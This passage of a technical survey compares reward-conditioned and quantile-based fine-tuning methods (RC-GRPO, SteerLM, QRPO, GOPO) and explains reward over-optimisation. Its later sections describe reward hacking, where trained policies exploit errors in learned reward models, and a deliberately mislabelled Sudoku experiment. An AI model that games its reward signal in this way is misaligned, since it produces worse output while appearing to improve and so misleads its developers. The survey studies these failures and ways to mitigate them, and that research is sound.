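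*RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used reward tokens to fix a weakness of GRPO. GRPO compares each attempt with its group's average and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

The model first trained on successful and failed attempts, with a token in each prompt marking the reward as high or low. During reinforcement learning, each attempt in a group received one of the two tokens at random. In use, the model always gets the high-reward token. If the model succeeded 95% of the time with the high-reward token and 20% with the low-reward one, eight attempts with the high-reward token would all succeed in 66% of groups. The model would learn nothing from those groups because every attempt would earn the same reward. With four attempts for each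 token, all eight would succeed in about 0.1% of groups.

The tasks required a series of calls to software tools. On the 80 test tasks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 85% with both stages and 74% when the reinforcement learning left out the tokens. For a Llama model, the figures were 49% and 46%, a difference of two tasks. Adding tokens during reinforcement learning helped neither model if its earlier training had used only successful attempts. Most of the benefit therefore came from first learning to tell good attempts from bad ones.

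The explanation in terms of varied rewards has weaker support. Zhong and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest normalised reward in each group late in training. The gap was 3.58 with both stages, 3.46 without the tokens in reinforcement learning, and 3.51 with the tokens only in reinforcement learning. The last of these models solved just 46% of the tasks.

The reward in this experiment is a program that checks whether the task was completed, so the experiment does not test preferences. A learned reward seldom gives two answers exactly the same score. But when the answers in a group are nearly alike, dividing by the tiny standard deviation of their scores magnifies the reward model's errors. Mixing high and low tokens might help.

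### Use in 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA still described SteerLM as an alignment method in the documentation for a 2025 release of its NeMo software, and its *SteerLM 2.0* page gives instructions for the newer version. Researchers now use the method partly as a point of comparison. *Steerable by Design* (2026) compares a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to respond to conditioning signals during pretraining with a smaller model fine-tuned on SteerLM-style labels.

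Other work uses the HelpSteer attributes without conditional fine-tuning. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses HelpSteer2 ratings to define many targets and tests whether a language model can match answers to them. *ORBIT* (2026) makes answers more helpful, coherent and concise by changing the model's internal activations, without training the model or using the ratings.

No public evidence shows that a leading developer trains its main models in 2026 by conditioning on learned rewards, though companies disclose only part of their methods. The largest published SteerLM models have 70 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. The ratings proved easier to reuse than the method, because a reward model trained on HelpSteer2 can label text for SteerLM, supply the reward for PPO, or choose the pairs for DPO equally well.

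## QRPO: using the quantile itself as the reward

Quark and SteerLM put a completion's score into the prompt, so the user has to request a good one. QRPO leaves the prompt unchanged and uses the quantile as the reward. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) introduced it in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* to learn from a fixed collection of texts, as DPO does, but with single scored completions instead of pairs.

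### A reward with a known distribution

Before training, the reference model generates several completions of each prompt, and the reward model scores them. The quantile reward of a completion y is the share of these reference completions that score no higher:

q(x, y) = P( r(x, y′) ≤ r(x, y) ), where y′ is a random completion from π₀(· | x)

If 16 of 20 reference completions score no higher than y, the quantile reward of y is 0.8. Here a quantile is a number between 0 and 1, not one of K groups. The formula compares only scores for the same prompt, so the undetermined constant C(x) has no effect.

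Suppose no two scores are tied. The reference completions with a quantile reward of at most 0.3 are the lowest-scoring 30%, so a random reference completion has a 30% chance of being one of them. The same reasoning applies to every other threshold between 0 and 1, so q is uniformly distributed under the reference model. This holds for any prompt and any reward model, however the original scores are distributed.

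### From the partition function to a regression

Written out with its constant factor, the best policy for a reward R under a KL penalty is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x), the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1. It equals the average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's completions. That average is usually very hard to estimate, because a few rare completions with high scores dominate it. If the scores follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1, a reasonable estimate takes about e¹⁰⁰ samples per prompt, a number with 44 digits. DPO avoids the problem by comparing two completions of the same prompt, so that Z(x) cancels.

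With the quantile reward, no estimate is necessary. The average over a uniform distribution is an integral with a simple solution:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

Z is now the same for every prompt. Taking the logarithm of the best policy gives a target for each completion, and QRPO trains the policy to match it by minimising the squared difference:

loss = ( q(x, y) − β log Z − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] )²

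For β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of a completion at quantile 0.5 by exp(5)/2,203, or about 0.07. The factor is 1.35 at quantile 0.8 and 10 at quantile 1.0. It equals 1 at quantile β log Z = 0.77, so only the top 23% of the reference model's completions become more probable, compared with the top 5% at β = 0.01.

Matrenok and colleagues observed the effect of this threshold in training. In one data set of preferred and rejected completions, the preferred ones had an average quantile of about 0.91 and the rejected ones about 0.45. With β = 0.1, the preferred completions became more probable and the rejected ones less. With β at 0.01 or below, both became less probable, because even 0.91 is below the threshold at those values.

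When reference completions tie on reward, their quantiles are no longer uniformly distributed. If 70% of them pass a test and the rest fail, every pass has a quantile of 1 and every failure has a quantile of 0.3. Z then depends on each prompt's pass rate, which the training code has to estimate by counting passes.

### Best-of-N and other transformations

Best-of-N sampling multiplies the original probability of a completion at quantile q by N q^(N − 1). The factor q^(N − 1) is the probability that the other N − 1 samples all score lower, and the factor N is there because the completion could be any of the N samples.

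If the reward is log q instead of q, then exp(R/β) is q^(1/β), and the best policy multiplies the original probability by (1/β + 1) q^(1/β). This is exactly best-of-N with N = 1/β + 1, a result known from two earlier methods, vBoN and BOND. Near the top of the range, log q is close to q − 1, and subtracting 1 from every reward does not change the best policy. QRPO with β = 0.1 therefore approximates best-of-11.

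The table shows how much each method multiplies the probability of a completion. The last column is the ideal result of one round of Quark with per-prompt quantiles and K = 5.

| Quantile | QRPO, β = 0.1 | Best-of-11 | Quark, top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.35 | 1.18 | Cut-off |
| 0.9 | 3.68 | 3.84 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 5 |

Designers can apply any increasing function f to the quantile, as long as the new partition function, ∫₀¹ exp(f(t)/β) dt, is finite. For example, they could restore a bell curve with an f that turns uniform numbers into normally distributed ones. Matrenok and colleagues prove that, for small β, all smooth, increasing functions with a finite value and a positive slope at 1 lead to nearly the same best policy, once β is rescaled to match the slope. In their preliminary experiments, however, log q did slightly worse than q, which they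 attribute to how training proceeds rather than to the best policy it could reach.

### A training target instead of a label

Quark uses the quantile to label the text, while QRPO uses it to determine how probable the text should become. QRPO directly lowers the probability of a completion below the threshold, which Quark never does, and the finished model has no low-quantile token that someone could misuse. But the finished model also has no setting for the strength of the selection, which the designer fixes by choosing β before training.

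Quark ranks each completion against a pool that improves as better completions enter it, while QRPO ranks it against completions from a frozen reference model. Once the policy is much better than that model, nearly all the policy's completions have quantiles close to 1, so the reward hardly distinguishes them. Matrenok and colleagues suggest training in several rounds, using the latest policy as the new reference model each time.

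They show that N rounds at β ideally give the same result as one round at β/N. Their proof assumes that the reward stays the same, but quantiles change when the reference model does. With the log q reward, two rounds at β = 0.1, with the second ranking against the updated reference model, are equivalent to picking the best of 11 × 11 = 121 samples, while one round at β = 0.05 is equivalent to picking the best of 21. Updating the reference model therefore makes the selection much stronger than the proof implies.

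Like per-prompt ranking in Quark, QRPO ignores how much a prompt's completions differ in quality. Its optimal policy has the same KL divergence from the reference model on every prompt, which is 1.30 at β = 0.1.

### The quantile as a chance of winning

The quantile reward q(x, y) is the probability that y scores higher than a random completion from the reference model. Its average over the policy's completions is the policy's win rate against the reference model when a judge always picks the higher-scoring completion. For the best policy at β = 0.1, this win rate is 0.90.

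QRPO can thus be understood as maximising a win rate, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) argues that win rate is the only evaluation grounded in preference data alone. Such data consist of prompts, pairs of completions and a choice within each pair. An evaluation must measure how good a model is on some set of prompts, compared with some opponent, and the paper requires two things of it.

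The first requirement covers the simplest case, where there is one prompt and the model and its opponent each always write one fixed completion. The evaluation must then rise with the probability that people prefer the model's completion to the opponent's. Otherwise a model could score well by writing what people reject.

The second requirement is that cases count in proportion to how often they occur. If a model behaves like model A 30% of the time and like model B 70% of the time, its evaluation must be 0.3 times A's plus 0.7 times B's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

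Every model is a mixture of single completions. The second requirement therefore breaks any evaluation down into comparisons between two fixed completions, and the first determines how to value each of those. What remains is

average of h( P(y preferred to y₀ | x) )

over prompts x, the model's completions y and the opponent's completions y₀, where h is any strictly increasing function. If h leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate.

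By this argument, a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of preference pairs is not a sound measure of a policy, because the policy might never write those texts. Average reward is a sound measure if the Bradley–Terry model is true and h is the log-odds. But Bradley–Terry is a strong assumption about people's preferences. Under it, if people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, they must prefer A to C 78% of the time, and real preferences may not follow this rule.

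The argument is less restrictive than "only" suggests, because the choice of h can change which model is better. Suppose one model beats the opponent 60% of the time on every prompt, and another wins 95% of the time on half the prompts and 20% on the rest. The first has the higher average win rate (60% to 57.5%), but the second has the higher average log-odds of winning (0.78 to 0.41). Which model is better also depends on the opponent.

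The second requirement is also disputable, because it excludes any evaluation that gives credit for variety, such as the quality of the best of several attempts. For example, if one model solves only problem A and another solves only problem B, a mixture of the two is more likely than either to solve one of the two problems, chosen at random, in two attempts. The argument is convincing for a user who reads one answer, but not for one who generates ten and keeps the best. A developer may also have information beyond preferences, such as whether an answer is true.

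Zhang and Ranganath find that methods that directly optimise win rate do worse in practice than their theory suggests, because they are hard to optimise. Optimisation success predicts performance better than the choice among these objectives does.

### Where the ranking and real win rates differ

A quantile is a true win probability only if people always choose the completion with the higher score, but people are inconsistent when two texts are close in quality. Suppose five reference completions score 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and a new one scores 0.5. Its quantile is 1.0, but under the Bradley–Terry model people would prefer it in only 57% of comparisons. If the five scores were 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the new one 10, its quantile would still be 1.0, so QRPO would give it the same reward even though people would prefer it in 97% of comparisons.

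Some preferences don't fit any ranking. For example, if the reference model writes completions A, B and C equally often, and people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time, then each completion wins half its comparisons against a random reference completion. But under any ranking, their quantiles would be one third, two thirds and 1, so training would favour one of them for no reason.

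The reward model can also rank completions in the wrong order. The quantile then reflects the reward model's ranking, not human preferences. Mistakes at the top of the ranking have the largest effect because training raises the probability of those completions the most.

### Results on chat

Matrenok and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Both had already been trained to follow instructions, but without reinforcement learning. The prompts came from two public collections, Magpie-Air (98,000 for training) and UltraFeedback (about 61,000). ArmoRM, a public reward model, supplied the scores for QRPO.

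They compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO. REBEL also uses regression, fitting the difference between two completions' scores, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that adjusts for length. They trained 225 models with each method, varying the learning rate, β and the source of the completions, and chose the best by ArmoRM's scores on separate prompts.

The final test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers to 805 questions with a GPT-4 model's answers. The table gives length-corrected win rates.

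| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 |

QRPO scores highest with Llama. With Mistral, it roughly ties with SimPO, and on UltraFeedback with DPO as well. The reported errors are at most 0.4 points, but they don't include the variation between training runs, because repeating each run would have taken too much compute. A 1.4-point lead over SimPO could therefore disappear in a second run. QRPO is competitive with good pairwise methods, and the results suggest it has a small advantage with Llama.

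The reward model ArmoRM was used both to train the models and to select the winners, and AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge in place of people. We therefore still don't know whether readers would prefer QRPO's answers. The Quark summaries are a reason for caution, because they scored well with a reward model but lost when GPT-4 judged them.

### One reference sample and a very small β

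The chat models used settings far from those in the worked example. β ranged from 0.0003 to 0.003, and the best results came at 0.0003, where the optimal policy approximates best-of-3,334. QRPO estimated each quantile from only one reference completion per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback.

With one reference completion, the estimated quantile is 1 if the training text scores at least as high as the reference and 0 otherwise. This estimate is noisy but unbiased, since the average of many such estimates would be the true quantile. With β = 0.0003, the threshold is 0.998, and at the start of training, each update pushes a losing completion down about 400 times as strongly as it pushes a winning one up. The policy cannot come close to such targets. It improves because training lowers the probability of bad completions more than that of good ones, and some of the lost probability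 goes to better text outside the training data.

Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that nothing controls where this probability goes. They saw models improve quickly at small β and later deteriorate sharply, and they advise against using small β for models that must handle many kinds of task. The exact formula for Z is an advance, but these chat results do not test the policy it describes.

The reward rose steadily with the number of reference samples when the training texts came from the reference model itself, but one to three samples were nearly enough when the texts came from a stronger model, as in Magpie-Air. A text that beats almost everything the reference model writes will probably beat the first sample too, so further samples add little information.

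### Code and length

Matrenok and colleagues also trained the Llama model on about 2,600 programming problems from LeetCode, with the share of tests passed as the reward and 20 reference samples per problem. On new problems, the QRPO model's programs passed 32.7% of the tests on average, compared with 30.2% for DPO, 26.1% for REBEL, 22.3% for SimPO and 20.9% for the model before training. The margins of error for QRPO and DPO almost touch. Because this reward is hand-written, the experiment supports the method but provides no evidence about rewards learned from human preferences.

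To study length bias, they compared the length of each trained model's answers with how much training had raised or lowered the probability of those answers. For the Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, DPO and SimPO favoured longer answers, while QRPO and REBEL showed no clear trend. SimPO's answers were shorter overall, but it still favoured the longer ones among them.

The proposed explanation is that ArmoRM's training reduced its preference for length, and that DPO and SimPO lose this benefit because they keep only which of two completions scored higher. However, QRPO used only one reference completion on Magpie-Air, so it also reduced each score to a win or a loss. The cause may lie elsewhere, perhaps in the squared loss that QRPO and REBEL share.

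The result for Llama on UltraFeedback also complicates the claim. Correcting for length lowered QRPO's win rate there from 65.6% to 49.8%, but raised the win rates of DPO and SimPO. One would expect a drop this large if QRPO's answers were much longer than the opponent's. In the same setting, SimPO's uncorrected ArmoRM score was higher than QRPO's (0.1539 to 0.1504).

### Later work on ranks and quantiles

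*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to GRPO. It replaces GRPO's scaled scores with evenly spaced numbers, from 2 for the best completion in a group to −2 for the worst. If four completions score 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 5, GRPO gives them about −0.64, −0.58, −0.52 and 1.73, while GOPO gives them −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2. This makes GOPO less sensitive to one extreme score, but it also turns tiny differences in score into large ones.

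The GOPO experiments used reward models to train Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on Reddit summaries and general chat. GPT-5 judged the answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and a majority decided the winner. After the same number of training steps, GOPO's win rate against GRPO ranged from 46% to 62% and was mostly above 50%. With the largest model, the advantage was clearer for summaries than for chat. GOPO also reached GRPO's best reward on held-out prompts in about half as many steps.

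Part of this speed may come from larger updates. With eight completions per prompt, GOPO's numbers have about 1.7 times the variance of GRPO's, and Choi and colleagues report that the policy moves away from the reference model faster. Comparing the two methods at the same KL divergence would show how much the ranking itself contributes.

*RRC* (2026) brings the reward closer to an actual win rate. One version compares each new answer directly with anchor answers from a reference policy and builds the reward from the results. This method doesn't need a single score that ranks all the answers, so circular preferences need not distort the reward. Each new answer requires a separate comparison with every anchor.

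QRPO's first author has since extended the quantile reward to the case where users generate several answers and keep the best. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy for maximizing the highest quantile among k attempts. For k = 1, this policy is the same as QRPO's. In experiments on difficult programming problems with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, training with k = 1 usually gave the largest improvement for a single attempt, but models trained with k = 2 or 4 did better when they had more attempts. The reward was again the share of tests passed, so the approach remains untested with rewards learned from preferences.

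A transformation can also account for the reward model's uncertainty. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), the reward model predicts both a score and a standard deviation for each answer, and the "quantile" is a point in that predicted range, not a rank among completions. At the 10% point, an answer with a score of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets 0.36, while an answer with a score of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1 gets 0.67, so the more certain answer gets the higher reward. Training on lower points in the range gave better answers, as judged by a larger reward model.

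## Over-optimisation: when the learned reward ranks answers wrongly

Every method described so far treats the text that the reward model ranks highest as good. If the ranking is wrong, stronger training can make the text worse. Over-optimisation is when the reward used in training still rises while true quality falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed it with human judges, both when they selected summaries by ROUGE and when they let PPO move far from the reference model. Tracking true quality throughout training with human judges is expensive, because each stage produces new text to judge.

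### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose score they defined as true quality. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Gao and colleagues then optimised against a proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

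The table shows some answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| N | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

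The correct answer, sponge, is chosen at N = 10, but at larger N the learned reward ranks tornado above it. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it scores pothole above sponge. The experiment therefore measures how far the small reward model diverges from the large one, but not how far the large one diverges from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the experiment's main limitation.

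### The two curves

Single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions follow a smooth curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for N = 10 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. The gain in gold score is approximately

best-of-N: R(d) = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b log d)

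where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The constant a describes how quickly quality improves at first, and b how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or about the best of 147 answers, and the whole gain is gone at d = 4, or about the best of 24 million. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls more slowly afterwards.

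Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000 well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had. Their formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold near zero, where its slope is infinite.

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so the same divergence reflects different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

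Larger proxies had a smaller b, so quality peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved the results, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters started at a higher quality and gained less than the smaller policy, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

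### What later studies confirm and correct

The results reviewed in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) agree that larger reward models are harder to over-optimise. The review notes that Gao and colleagues' finding about policy size is based on only two sizes. It also lists an earlier study in which more capable agents often exploited a faulty reward more, earning a higher proxy reward and a lower true one. Gao and colleagues' finding is therefore weak evidence that today's much larger policies are no better at exploiting a reward model.

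Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They analyse a simplified setting in which the qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. If the policy may move a KL divergence of at most K, and the reward model learns from M comparisons, then

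gain in quality ≤ s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Either the permitted divergence or the data sets the limit. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further optimisation can gain nothing and may do harm. If p were 1%, for example, 100,000 comparisons would support a divergence of about 6.9, which corresponds to the best of about 2,700 answers. Nobody can measure p directly, so the formula is more useful for showing how the limit grows than for setting it.

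To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). Peak quality rose roughly in line with √log M, which grows by only 40% over that 500-fold range. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for √log M), so the exact form is uncertain, but both fitted far better than √M (0.803). Collecting more labels of the same kind therefore brings rapidly diminishing returns. In these experiments they selected or reweighted existing answers, and they leave tests with trained policies and human preferences to future work.

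*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as optimisation grows stronger. Quality may rise throughout or fall from the start, instead of rising and then falling. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple case in which an inaccurate reward does no harm. If the proxy equals true quality plus a constant, every score is wrong but the order is right, so best-of-N always picks the best answer. Quantiles also depend only on the order, so only errors that change the order matter for Quark.

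### How much of the top fifth is error

Gao and colleagues also analyse a case that makes it possible to calculate what sorting into quantiles does. Suppose that each answer's score is its true quality plus an error, that the two are independent, and that both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. Then the expected quality of an answer with score r is

r × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

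If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, a text's expected quality is half its score. The scores have a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41, and the top fifth of any normal distribution averages 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. With K = 5, the texts that receive the top token therefore average 1.98 in score but only 0.99 in quality. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of error.

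| Variance of error | Average score of the top fifth | Average quality of the top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 0.25 | 1.57 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.98 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 3.13 | 0.63 |

When the reward model is noisier, the top group has a higher average reward but lower average quality. Average reward is therefore a poor measure of success, especially when it comes from the same model that sorted the answers.

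In this calculation, stricter selection always raises both the score and the quality, but quality rises less. Since gold scores do fall in the experiments, Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors there must behave differently. They think this is mainly because the policy moves into text unlike anything the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

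### What repeated exploration adds

An ideal round of Quark makes the top fifth of texts five times as probable, which is a KL divergence of log 5, or about 1.6. If each round selected the top fifth of new texts from the latest policy, four rounds would reach 6.4, slightly more than best-of-1,000. Real training falls short of this, and Quark also keeps older texts in its pool, which slows the increase in divergence. In the Reddit experiment, however, Abadal Lloret and colleagues ranked each summary only against others from the current round.

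An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how repeated selection can go wrong. A model has three possible answers to a prompt, A, B and C, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. C is rare, but the reward model scores it highly for an irrelevant feature and ranks it first, with A second and B third. The table shows what happens if each round keeps exactly the top fifth.

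| Stage | A | B | C | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| After round 1 | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.85 |
| After round 2 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.65 |
| After round 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

The first round clearly improves quality, because the reward model ranks the two common answers correctly. Over the next two rounds, the average reward keeps rising while quality drops below its starting level. Testing the reward model on the original outputs would hardly have revealed the problem, since C made up only 2% of them.

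Exploration also makes the reward model's errors larger relative to the real differences in quality between answers. As the policy improves, its answers to a prompt become more alike in quality, and the reward model becomes less accurate on them because its training comparisons came from an earlier policy. Suppose the standard deviation of quality falls from 1 to 0.5 while that of the error rises from 1 to 1.5. The top fifth of answers by learned reward then scores 2.21 above the average answer but is only 0.22 better, so 90% of its apparent advantage is error.

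This may have happened to the Quark summaries, which scored higher than PPO's but won only 36% of the comparisons GPT-4 judged. A single comparison at the end of training cannot confirm it, because it does not show whether earlier rounds produced better summaries. Gao and colleagues did not test Decision Transformer, on which Quark draws, but they suggest measuring the gold score that such a model achieves for each proxy score it is asked for. The later experiments in this section used best-of-N, reweighting or reinforcement learning, so there is still no measurement of how quickly a model trained with reward tokens over-optimises.

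### Extreme scores and wrong orders

Quantiles do protect against a few extreme scores. Suppose the reward model scores almost every answer near 0, but gives 10,000 to one nonsense answer that the reference model writes once in a million times. Reinforcement learning could raise the average reward by 10 by training the model to write that answer once in a thousand times. The KL divergence would be only 0.006, so an ordinary KL penalty would not prevent this. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) cites the more general result that a KL penalty can fail if the reward's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are not rare enough.

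When rewards are converted to quantiles, the nonsense gets the same token as every other text in the top fifth. An ideal round raises the nonsense's probability from one in a million to five in a million, whether its score is 10,000 or just above the cut-off. QRPO has a similar limit, because no completion can have a quantile reward above 1.

But the nonsense is still in the top group, so its probability can multiply by five again in the next round and would reach 39% after eight such rounds. A text this rare might never appear in the samples, but a common habit, such as copying a sentence from the post, will appear for many prompts. Ranking limits how fast the policy can learn a bad habit in one round but does not identify the habit as bad.

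Ranking also magnifies small errors in the learned reward when a prompt's answers are equally good. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and all 96 sampled answers say "Canberra" in slightly different words. Every difference in score is error, but Quark still gives a fifth of the answers the top token. With raw scores and a fixed KL penalty, these small errors would change the policy only slightly.

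A reward model's errors tend to be systematic, whereas errors that were random for each answer would mostly cancel out over many prompts. If the reward model scores answers that repeat the question slightly too high, those answers will get the top token for thousands of prompts, and the policy will learn to repeat the question.

### Where the wrong order comes from

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, distinguish three ways in which a learned reward comes to favour bad text:

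- Annotators mislabel a group of examples in the same way.
- A harmless feature happens to go with good examples in the training data. In one set of annotated translations, experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as free of errors, and a translation model trained on the resulting reward put ellipses in more than three quarters of its translations.
- The training data contain no examples of some kind of text. One reward model for faithful summaries had never seen a summary shorter than seven tokens, and over 90% of the summaries written by the model trained on it had one or two tokens at most.

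To study the first cause under controlled conditions, they turned Sudoku into a writing task. A small model received the first 36 to 80 numbers of a completed grid and had to write the rest. They trained the reward model on a million grids, half labelled valid and half invalid. The grids labelled valid included 500 invalid ones that ended in 7, and no other grid in the data ended in 7. These mistakes made up 0.05% of the labels.

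The reward model classified 99.3% of held-out grids correctly. But when Pang and colleagues gave it 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7, it classified all of them as valid. A model trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid completed 74.7% of grids correctly. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the model's grids ended in 7, and fewer than 15% were valid even though its average reward was above 0.8.

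The experiment shows that a learned reward can be accurate on held-out data and still fail on the trained policy's outputs. The test grids came from the same source as the training grids, so almost none of them ended in 7, whereas almost all of the policy's grids did. But the experiment was designed only to show that such a failure is possible. The models were tiny, the mistakes were perfectly consistent, and Pang and colleagues chose the KL penalty that gave the highest reward rather than the one that best protects against over-optimisation. Ordinary labelling errors are less consistent, and their effect on quantiles depends on how widely annotators share them.

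Quark might or might not have avoided this fault for longer. The imitation model already wrote mostly valid grids, and the reward model presumably scored most of them near 1 too. Tiny differences between these scores would then determine which grids reached the top fifth, and an invalid grid scored at 0.999 would rank above a valid one scored at 0.998.

### Several reward models instead of one

Combining reward models that make different mistakes should cancel some of the errors. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. They combined the five scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a constant times the variance, which treats disagreement between the models as a sign of uncertainty.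 Two invented answers show how the rules differ when the constant is 0.5.

| Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 7 | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.7 |

The average ranks the second answer higher because of one model's mistake, while the other two rules rank the first higher. An advantage of the average is that the models' undetermined constants C(x) do not affect how it ranks answers to the same prompt, whereas the other two rules need the constants aligned first.

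Coste and colleagues used the same design as Gao and colleagues, with open models and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. They also tested the effect of getting a quarter of the labels wrong. With best-of-N up to N = 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score over that of single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation.

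In the calculation for the top fifth, averaging five reward models with independent errors would cut the error variance from 1 to 0.2 and raise the average quality from 0.99 to 1.28. But models trained on the same comparisons share some errors. If half of the error variance is common to all five, averaging cuts the variance only to 0.6 and raises the quality to 1.11. Even an unlimited number of models would not raise it above 1.14.

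Eisenstein and colleagues found evidence of shared errors in practice. They used human preferences instead of a gold model, and built some ensembles from reward models that differed in pretraining and others from models that differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds of ensemble still had several faults that policies exploited. The cautious rules cannot help with such faults, because a mistake that all the models make causes no disagreement. Coste and colleagues' results are therefore probably close to the best case, because their gold model's preferences are perfectly consistent apart from the random noise they added.

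### KL penalties and fewer quantiles

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move, but it does not make the reward model more accurate. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score at any given divergence from the starting policy was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. Coste and colleagues had to set the penalty to 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation with a single reward model, which noticeably reduced quality. With a cautious ensemble of reward models, a penalty of 0.01 was enough.

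Quark's penalty has a weaker effect because it gives the reference model a share of only about 5%. For one-token answers in the equal-variance example, this lowers the average score from 1.98 to 1.89 and the average quality from 0.99 to 0.94. Quality is still half the score, so the penalty reduces real improvement and error by the same proportion.

Using fewer quantiles also weakens the selection, because the top token then stands for a larger share of the texts. Whether this helps depends on the kind of error in the reward model. The second column of the table below is for normally distributed errors with the same variance as quality. The third is for a reward model that is accurate except that it ranks 1% of texts above all others, although their quality is −3.

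| K | Quality of top group, normal errors | Quality of top group, blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.32 |
| 20 | 1.46 | 1.12 |
| 50 | 1.71 | −0.17 |

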